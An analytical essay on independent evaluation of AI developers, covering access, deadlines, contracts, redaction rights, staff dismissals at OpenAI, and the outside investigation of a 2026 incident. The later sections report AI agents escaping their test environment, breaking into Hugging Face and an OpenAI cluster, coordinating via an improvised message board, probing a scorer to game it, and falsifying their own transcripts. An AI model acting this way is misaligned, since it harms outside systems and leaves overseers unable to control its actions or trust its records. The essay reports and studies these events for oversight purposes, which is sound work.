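2. It asks for transcripts from that checkpoint and finds the instructions.
3. It asks what had changed in training just beforehand, and learns of a new type of reward.
4. It asks whether the developer removed that reward, and whether the final version still leaves such instructions.

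The results and the new reward are invented for illustration. At three days per round, the four rounds take 12 days, and writing takes two more. An evaluator with five days would report a drop in the scores without being able to explain it.

Giving the evaluator more information at the start can make up for some of the lost time, but only if that information saves work, as access to the probabilities behind a model's answers does. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with little time probably can't use much additional information.

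### How each side can exploit a deadline

A developer can defeat a short evaluation by answering slowly, without refusing anything. In the five-day example, taking three days to answer instead of two reduces the number of full rounds from one to zero. The evaluator notices the delay but can't tell whether the developer is stalling or its engineers are busy.

Developers can also replace the model on the last day of testing, or choose a release date that leaves little time for inconvenient questions. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing of assessments that use non-public information. The terms build in some delays. When Apollo needs OpenAI's approval before a conversation, even a day's wait could set back a short inquiry.

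The evaluator can exploit the deadline too. If it wants more time, it can save its most burdensome request for the fourth day and then demand an extension, or report that the developer failed to supply the evidence. It can also widen the scope shortly before a launch, for example from whether a model can hack to how well the company protects the model's weights. The developer must then do a lot of unplanned work or appear to be hiding something. Developers therefore have good reason to resist an unlimited duty to answer.

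### Timetables, deadlines and extensions

An agreed timetable can deal with most of these tactics. The window should open when the evaluator's access works, not when the contract is signed, because the accounts may arrive days later. The timetable should also set a last day for new requests, with an exception for questions that arise from a recent answer. That would prevent the evaluator from saving up its requests while still letting it follow up on what it learns.

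Response deadlines are among the easiest duties to enforce because a dated request and a dated reply are enough to prove lateness, without evidence of motive. Concealment is hard to prove. The developer might have one business day to supply anything on a standard list and three for anything that requires a search. The contract also has to define what counts as an answer, or "we're looking into it" would meet the deadline. An answer could be the material itself, a refusal with reasons, or a firm date with an explanation.

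The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show why deadlines are needed. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse unreasonably. But the published terms set no deadline for an answer, so OpenAI could leave a request pending until the pilot's six weeks ran out, without declining it. An appeal would use up more of that time, and the pilot, which starts in early December, also runs through the Christmas holidays. A simple fix would be to treat any request unanswered after, say, five business days as refused.

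Extending the window by a day for every day the developer is late would take away what it gains by stalling. If an answer due on Tuesday came on Thursday, the evaluator would get two more days and could still complete its round. Similarly, building contracts commonly give the builder a later completion date if the client holds up the work. The evaluator shouldn't get extra days for its own delays or for requests outside the agreed scope.

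An extension protects the public only if the developer delays the release until it ends. A developer is unlikely to let a small non-profit postpone a major launch indefinitely, so a contract might cap the total extension at ten days. If the developer released the model before the evaluation was finished, the system card would have to say so and list the requests still open. This would at least prevent the developer from presenting the evaluation as complete.

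### Standing access

Evaluators who can search a company's records themselves spend much less time waiting. In the example, cutting the wait from two days to zero triples the number of rounds. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to having this access, although it still has to ask for excluded material.

Even an evaluator working inside a company may not get all the information it needs. UA.News reports that OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods. Apollo has four months, but if its evidence points to a model outside the agreement, it has to negotiate for access as an outsider would.

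Standing access also removes the pressure to finish, because an evaluator with no closing date can always look for one more document while the public waits. Reuters reported that METR's October proposals called for assessments to be published promptly. A fixed date for each report would serve that purpose, and the evaluator could carry unanswered questions over to the next report.

### Changes and corrections

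The longer an evaluation lasts, the more likely the model is to change before release. One solution is to test both early and late versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one, but said it was an open scientific question how to define similarity.

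The developer should therefore notify the evaluator of changes and not decide alone which ones are important. The notice could describe the changes to the model's training, tools, instructions and safeguards, and identify the new version by its digital fingerprint. The evaluator could then repeat a small set of tests and investigate further if the results had changed. After release, the same duty could cover the changes that UK AISI listed as possible reasons to retest, such as adding web search, retraining the model for a specialised field, or enabling it to handle longer documents.

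A continuing duty to correct would cover answers that were wrong from the start or became wrong later. Suppose a developer attests in May that its internal results don't contradict the evaluator's, then runs a new test in July that contradicts them. The attestation was true when the developer signed it, but readers of the evaluator's report are still relying on it. Under a comparable rule in American civil procedure, a party that learns an earlier answer was materially incomplete or incorrect must correct it in good time, unless the other side already knows.

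The same duty should apply to evaluators. If an evaluator finds that its scoring software counted correct answers as failures, the developer may have weakened its safeguards because of the error. Both sides also need to know when the duty ends, since nobody can monitor old answers forever. The duty should probably last as long as anyone is entitled to rely on the finding.

### When a finding should expire

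Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, add extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatically monitor whatever changes fastest.

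For example, an evaluator might report that one version of a model can't break into a well-defended network when it has no web access, the company's monitor is running and each attempt costs no more than $1,000. The finding would lapse if the developer retrained the model, gave it web access or switched off the monitor. If the report didn't state these conditions, the developer could accurately quote "can't break into a well-defended network" about a product the evaluator never tested.

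The spending limit matters because a finding can go out of date even if the model stays the same. As computing gets cheaper, attackers will be able to afford attempts that the evaluator could not. OpenAI cites hacking tests in which the UK institute let models process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound.

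The developer will usually be the first to know that a condition has failed, and it has the least reason to disclose the failure. The safest approach is to give each finding an end date, perhaps three months away, and renew it only if the developer attests that the conditions still hold. A developer that said nothing would then lose the finding, whereas it would keep the benefit of an open-ended one.

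Conditions can also be too strict. If every minor update cancelled a finding, a developer that updated its model weekly would never have a valid one, and evaluators would spend their time repeating old tests. The conditions should cover only changes that could alter the conclusion, but the developer and evaluator have to set them before anyone knows for certain which changes could do that.

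## Contracts and control over publication

Deadlines and duties to correct old answers bind a developer only if a contract or a law contains them. Contracts between developers and evaluators are mostly private, but in November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release.

### What OpenAI's contracts protect

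The excerpts define three things as confidential:

- any information about OpenAI, its business or its technology that the evaluator receives or gains access to through the work
- the evaluator's own work product
- the terms of the agreement itself

The evaluator's results are therefore confidential as soon as it produces them. Another clause extends confidentiality to the outputs of "non-public models", meaning any version that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Suppose an evaluator tests both the version that customers will use and a helpful-only version, which shows what the model can do without its safeguards. In June, OpenAI releases only the customer version. If the evaluator proposes to publish in July, the helpful-only results still come from a non-public model.

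The agreement's own terms are confidential, which makes OpenAI's promises harder to enforce. If OpenAI promised an evaluator training records and never sent them, the evaluator couldn't say so publicly without disclosing a term of the agreement, which would itself be a breach.

Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they must leave out confidential information unless OpenAI has permitted its use in writing, and they must submit the text for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. If OpenAI refused approval for another reason, the evaluator would have to persuade a court that the contract implied a limit.

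The ordinary exceptions cover information that is public, that the evaluator already had, or that it legitimately received from someone else. A more generous set of exceptions seems to come from a different form of agreement, since it refers to a "Researcher" instead of a "Supplier". Under it, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, and the researcher can publish results from a generally available version without approval. Two years is a long time in this field. Information that OpenAI disclosed to a researcher in December 2024, when its o1 model was new, would stay confidential until December 2026.

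These terms also allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, although the researcher must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. An evaluator that found a serious danger but had no legal duty to report it couldn't rely on this exception.

None of the published clauses requires OpenAI to supply a document, answer a question or keep a model available. The full contracts may still include such a duty, because OpenAI chose the excerpts to explain its rules on confidentiality and publication. A separate schedule might list what each evaluator should receive. OpenAI says it gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it, but that describes its practice and may not be a contractual promise.

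### If the documents never came

If a contract requires the developer to hand over its monitoring records by 1 March and the developer never does, the evaluator could ask a court for money or for an order to deliver the records, or it could end the contract.

Damages normally aim to put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. If the developer had supplied the records, the evaluator would have written a better report, but a non-profit that gives its reports away would not have earned more from it. The evaluator could try to recover wasted costs instead. If four people worked for five weeks at $4,000 each per week, the work cost $80,000. If the missing records made a quarter of that work useless, the loss is $20,000. The people who would have relied on the report lost the most, and the evaluator generally can't claim on their behalf.

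Even if the evaluator were certain to notice the breach, prove it and win its case, the developer would face only embarrassment and a bill for $20,000 plus legal costs. A damaging finding shortly before a stock market listing could cost the developer far more.

Because money is a poor remedy here, the evaluator can reasonably argue for a court order instead. A judge could easily order a company to deliver specified records, but ordering continuing cooperation is harder because courts don't want to supervise a relationship. In 1997, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order a supermarket chain to keep a loss-making shop in Sheffield open, although its lease required this until 2014. One reason was that the court might have had to rule repeatedly on whether the chain was running the shop properly. An order for engineers to answer an evaluator's questions candidly for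 four months would raise the same problem.

A serious breach usually allows the other side to end the contract. But confidentiality duties normally continue afterwards, so the evaluator might have to leave without saying why, which a developer with something to hide might welcome. American rules for listed companies address a similar problem by requiring a company that changes its auditor to disclose certain recent disagreements and file a letter in which the auditor says whether it agrees with the company's account. A contract could likewise preserve the evaluator's right to disclose that it has left, what information it did not receive, and how this affected its conclusions.

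The public usually can't sue over these contracts, but English and American law both let the parties give an outsider the right to enforce a term. If the developer agreed, a contract could give that right to a government testing body. Public authorities can also use powers that don't depend on an evaluator's contract. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

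### Drafting a promise that a court can enforce

The contract should include a schedule listing each item of information, its due date and the person responsible for providing it. "All monitoring records from the March training run, by 1 April" is much easier to enforce than "relevant monitoring records". For anything the evaluator can't check, such as whether the records are complete, the schedule can require a signed attestation.

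Agreed damages, which the parties set in advance for each breach, would avoid the need to prove a loss. A contract might set $50,000 for every day that a listed item is late. English courts enforce such a sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver for overstaying in a free car park, although the company running it had suffered no direct loss. American courts usually ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the harm, which may be harder to show when most of the harm falls on the public.

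The evaluator probably shouldn't keep the money a developer pays for a breach, because profiting from breaches would give it a reason to find them. In their September letter, evaluators opposed rewards that depend on findings. The developer could instead pay into a common fund for evaluations.

Disputes also need a quick decision. In British construction disputes, an adjudicator normally decides within 28 days, and the parties must comply with the decision even if they plan to challenge it later. But 28 days is longer than most pre-release evaluations last, and would take up most of Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI. The two sides could choose an arbitrator at the start, have them sign a confidentiality agreement, and require a decision within three business days. The arbitrator could read a document that the developer wanted to withhold, so the evaluator wouldn't have to argue about something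 it had never seen. Since arbitration is normally private, the contract should let the evaluator publish the outcome.

The main obstacle to all these terms is that developers don't have to accept them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for being able to dictate different terms to each of its four assessors, including very different amounts of time and access. Evaluators that negotiate separately can't easily insist on a strict contract if the developer can turn to another evaluator that asks for less. A published standard contract would at least show which protections each evaluator had given up.

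### The October talks over editorial control

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But in private negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited by Reuters in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

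Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

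Under these replies, the companies could still have a lot of control over publication. Anthropic's policy gives new evaluators the weakest right to publish, though they may be the most willing to question a company's habits. OpenAI's control depends on what counts as confidential, which under the 2025 excerpts could be almost everything the evaluator learned.

The terms announced over the next few weeks were better than those excerpts:

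| Terms | Approval before publication | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's excerpts of 2025 | Required in writing | No limit in the published clauses | No right in the published clauses |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Required | Not announced | Not announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Not required | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR considers the removal justified |
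| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How the redactions affect Apollo's conclusions |

Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, according to UA.News. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can write publicly about incidents and safety practices as well as risks. METR also has the right to dispute redactions in public, which is valuable because readers can't tell from a redacted passage alone whether it hides a customer's name or an embarrassing test result.

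### Apollo's terms

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. One will cover the incentives that training gives models, and the other will cover tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect a model working against it. Each report will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms thezvi quotes. UA.News reports that OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data could be unfavourable.

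Both limits depend on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors caught only 60 per cent of planted misbehaviour. OpenAI could ask to remove the figure because it might help an attacker, and this reason could be sincere even if the company was also relieved not to have it published. A consistency test would be easier to apply. If OpenAI had published a 90 per cent figure for an earlier model, it could hardly claim that the same measurement had become too sensitive to disclose.

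Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation on their word alone. If an engineer says, for example, that one monitor was switched off for two weeks in August, Apollo can look for logs that establish this independently or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that there is a process for getting statements about things assessors learn informally, according to Boise State Public Radio.

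There are good reasons for such a rule, since the engineer may be mistaken and a published remark might identify who made it. The right to report a refusal also puts pressure on OpenAI, because readers will suspect that it had something to hide. But how strongly they suspect this depends on how much Apollo can reveal about its request. "OpenAI declined to attest that its monitors ran throughout August" would alert any careful reader, while "OpenAI declined one attestation about monitoring" would not. The terms that thezvi quotes don't specify which of these statements Apollo could publish, or set a deadline after which silence counts as a refusal.

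### Trade secrets, security and the cost to findings

Developers have a serious case for confidentiality. An evaluator's employee might deliberately pass the design of a new model to a competitor, or use that knowledge in a later job at another company. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a developer that gave outsiders access without a confidentiality agreement could lose both the secret and its legal protection.

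Developers also have security reasons for caution. In October, METR announced in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A full description could help someone evade the system, and OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Attackers also target evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

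These concerns don't justify giving developers a general right to approve publications. Such a right protects secrets completely, but it also lets the developer suppress any finding. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also leave out criticism without being asked.

Narrow categories of redaction do much less damage, although even a narrow category can cover something important. Anthropic's list includes model architecture, and some new architectures may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes that reasoning harder to monitor. The evaluator can often avoid this conflict by publishing the architecture's effect on monitoring without describing its design. For example, it could report that monitors caught 60 per cent of planted misbehaviour in the new model and 90 per cent in the old one, which would give the public the information it needs without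 helping competitors much.

A short statement about what is missing from a report places almost no burden on the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they don't have to guess whether the missing material would have changed the conclusions.

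For vulnerabilities, delay may work better than permanent redaction. The evaluator could disclose immediately that a flaw exists, then publish the details once the developer has fixed it or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The delay protects users while the developer works on a fix, and the deadline gives the developer a reason to finish quickly.

Reuters reported two other measures under discussion in October. One was to have company employees observe embedded evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but it would discourage staff from speaking frankly. A log of the files that evaluators open would deter theft without putting a colleague in the room during interviews.

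Banning evaluators from working at two developers at the same time would be very disruptive if the ban applied to whole organisations, because there are so few experienced evaluators. METR, for example, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI and would have to choose between them. Applying the ban to individuals would protect the same secrets with much less disruption, and METR's team at Anthropic already works in isolation from its colleagues.

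### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even when a contract promises access to staff, employees decide how much to tell evaluators. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

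OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't check the investigation's findings because OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private.

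Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the open letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

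Later in October, The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gave a fuller account. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack.

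Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny giving any to outsiders. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang, however, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

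The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about unapproved channels, and the disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove what the researchers told Greenblatt. But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled, and Korbak's account of a dismissal without written reasons is worrying if accurate.

The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote in his posts that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees could lose their jobs for telling an evaluator too much, but will probably face no consequences for saying too little. In 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming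 document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly does this by telling employees to share information except in listed categories such as model architecture. A stronger rule would protect anything an employee says in good faith to a named evaluator through an approved, recorded channel, unless the subject is on the excluded list. The record would protect the developer against leaks and the employee against a false accusation. Employees aren't parties to the evaluator's contract, so that contract should expressly give them the right to enforce this protection, or their employment contracts should include the same promise.

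## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Two of the dismissed researchers had helped with the Hugging Face investigation, in which outsiders could ask OpenAI for evidence but could not compel it to provide any. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

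The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), includes a dated account of what they asked for and what OpenAI gave them.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The two sides settled the scope on 29 July, one day after METR published its own list of questions for such investigations. Six of the seven agreed questions closely matched that list. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together.

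OpenAI requested the seventh question, whether the hacking benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, although a faulty benchmark would take some of the blame off the company. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs could not be attacked in the required way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

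The agreement left out three of METR's questions: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the evidence came from the final week. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's attestation that they weren't missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

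The end date was reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but it excluded what the agents then did to OpenAI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI said little in its report about what followed.

### Two days become six

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators ended up making three visits of two days each.

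| Visit | What they asked for | Transcripts they had | Limit on AI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | Broader data on the whole incident | About 80, then about 285 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| 5–6 August | How OpenAI had assembled the data, talks with researchers, a higher limit | About 285 | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | Enough transcripts and information to check for gaps | About 1,300 | 400 million |

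Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected the first 80, along with about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a copy of the main board with 1.2 million entries. The copy arrived late on the last day. The investigators submitted a draft on 1 August in which they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI sent comments the next day and invited them back.

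On 3 August, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for data that would make them more confident that they had seen all the relevant activity. They called the proposal optional and said they were happy to continue without the data if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that assembling everything would take substantial additional time. The investigators had made their most important request easy to decline, but they had a reason to hurry because the public was waiting for the facts.

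During the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much was missing from the transcripts. The message board was a separate record of the same events, so each message should have been traceable to a transcript. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack. They could trace only three of those 15 to a transcript they had.

Because the sample was so small, three out of 15 is consistent with a true share between about 4 and 48 per cent. But the result was enough for the outside investigators to warn in their draft of 7 August that they probably had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. After allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated the share at roughly 30 per cent.

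On 12 August, OpenAI sent the investigators this result and invited them to examine a more complete set of transcripts. They listed what they would need to verify it, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of that. OpenAI chose the new transcripts with a simple search for the message board's address, which was much easier to check than its earlier search for signs of an intrusion.

The investigators repeated their test on 100 new messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and identified a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

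This check worked because the investigators had a second record, the message board, to compare with the transcripts. Every untraced message suggested a transcript they hadn't seen, so the board served the same purpose as an inventory in Dye's model. The investigators do not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything, but without the full copy of the board, they could not have measured the gap in the transcripts or shown OpenAI its size.

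### What the fuller record changed

After the second visit, the investigators still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could see which agents had written and read particular messages, and so reconstruct large joint projects. They also found that they had made a basic mistake in taking a recurring name on the message board for a phase of a project. The name belonged to an agent that had sent hundreds of work assignments to others.

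More seriously, the investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. This happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, although every case they saw was a small test. Their earlier search for deception had missed it. If they had published after the second visit, readers would probably not have learned that the logs were partly unreliable.

The improvement came partly from more data, but the investigators also had two extra days and ten times their original computing allowance, and they found the falsified records by following up on an earlier search. Their account doesn't show how much they would have found with more time but only the old transcripts.

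Even with six days, the investigators could not have read all the evidence without AI, and they relied on it heavily. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it sometimes described an agent's behaviour too charitably. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The investigators also wrote much of their report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer consult the evidence. They added one example during that time, so they could not confirm whether the agent had gone through with a risky experiment. Access to the records during drafting, perhaps in a supervised reading room, would have let them settle such points without taking data off site.

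### Who controlled the report

As usual, METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models for the AI analysis, which covered a cost of roughly $400,000. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

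The investigators secured the right to give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. It also commented on the drafts, and the investigators revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and labeled them as paraphrases. Readers can't check these paraphrases against the original reasoning, and the investigators admit they were sometimes unsure what it meant.

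The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. Like METR's Frontier Risk Report, the published account states that any redactions it doesn't note removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a useful protection because the investigators could have changed the statement if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it.

But a redaction can make a number impossible to check even when it doesn't affect the main conclusions. For example, the investigators calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the message board. The investigators thought this figure was too high, for reasons OpenAI redacted, and estimated 3 to 4 per cent instead.

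The investigators first sent OpenAI a draft on 1 August, and OpenAI drew partly on their work for its own report. They did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, and checking its claims was outside their scope. If the two sides had exchanged their factual findings, either could have challenged the other's mistakes or omissions before publication.

### An admission about future access

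Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that their worry about discouraging future invitations affected their drafting, editing and redaction, and that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They add that they "stand by" their substantive claims and their conclusions on the questions in scope.

These statements are compatible, because an investigator can report every finding accurately and still choose a milder word, put a criticism in a footnote or decide not to contest a minor redaction. The investigators don't say which choices the concern affected. The admission therefore casts more doubt on the report's tone, including its praise for OpenAI, than on its counts of messages and transcripts.

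The investigators' motive was partly public-spirited, since future investigations would help everyone, so choosing more principled investigators wouldn't remove the problem.

### The critics and the investigators

US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September about reports that OpenAI had restricted the investigation. Citing The New York Times, he said OpenAI had dictated the terms, allowed access to data covering only one week and limited other access. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and whether they had received unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole operation.

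The investigators' account supports much of this. The formal period was longer than a week, but almost all the evidence was from one week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, likewise reported that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The word "dictated" fits the dates better than the questions, most of which came from METR's list. As for denied requests, OpenAI did not provide the full set of data proposed on 3 August, and the transcripts it eventually supplied covered less than that proposal.

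Blumenthal also raised researchers' discovery, made since the report, that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website over several weeks. The 95 per cent figure is no reassurance about those posts, because it measures coverage of only one message board during one week. The investigators knew that agents had also communicated through other channels, but judged from the transcripts that these carried only a small minority of the messages relevant to the attack.

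Another senator, Josh Hawley, opened a subcommittee inquiry and sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

Other critics objected that the investigation was voluntary. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in outside experts such as METR.

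The investigators were much more positive. They thanked OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during an unusually busy period, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. Their thanks are mostly for how OpenAI behaved within the agreed scope, but the critics object mainly to who set that scope. OpenAI could freely share transcripts from one week and still prevent outsiders from examining the following week.

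The investigation also gave the public a new explanation for the attack. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the benchmark's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that he had believed the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

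### Why OpenAI widened the access

Both return visits followed drafts in which the investigators had described gaps in their evidence. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI arranged the last visit to address limitations noted in their second draft. This suggests that reporting a scope limitation can lead a developer to address it even when no contract or law requires it to. OpenAI had publicly announced that METR would assess the incident, and a report that its data didn't support confident conclusions would have been embarrassing.

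There are innocent explanations too. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, so its staff may have found and organised more data as they went. They may also have wanted the outsiders' help in understanding a complicated event. All of these explanations could be true at once, and the timing doesn't show which ones are.

The nearly complete transcripts arrived on 15 August, 17 days after the agreement and about two weeks after the investigators submitted their first draft. If the final report had been due in early August, it would have been much weaker. The investigators could wait because no product launch depended on their findings, an advantage that an evaluator testing a model shortly before release doesn't have.

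The investigators also had unusual leverage because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. A developer whose agents escaped without harming an outsider would face far less pressure to invite outside investigators. If it refused, there would be no published report to compare with this one. One successful engagement is therefore weak evidence of how often developers would cooperate, or of what OpenAI would have done if the investigators had demanded the excluded evidence and threatened to leave.

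OpenAI did continue to work with METR afterwards, so the report didn't end the relationship.

### The investigation METR had proposed

METR's 28 July proposal described a much deeper kind of investigation. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

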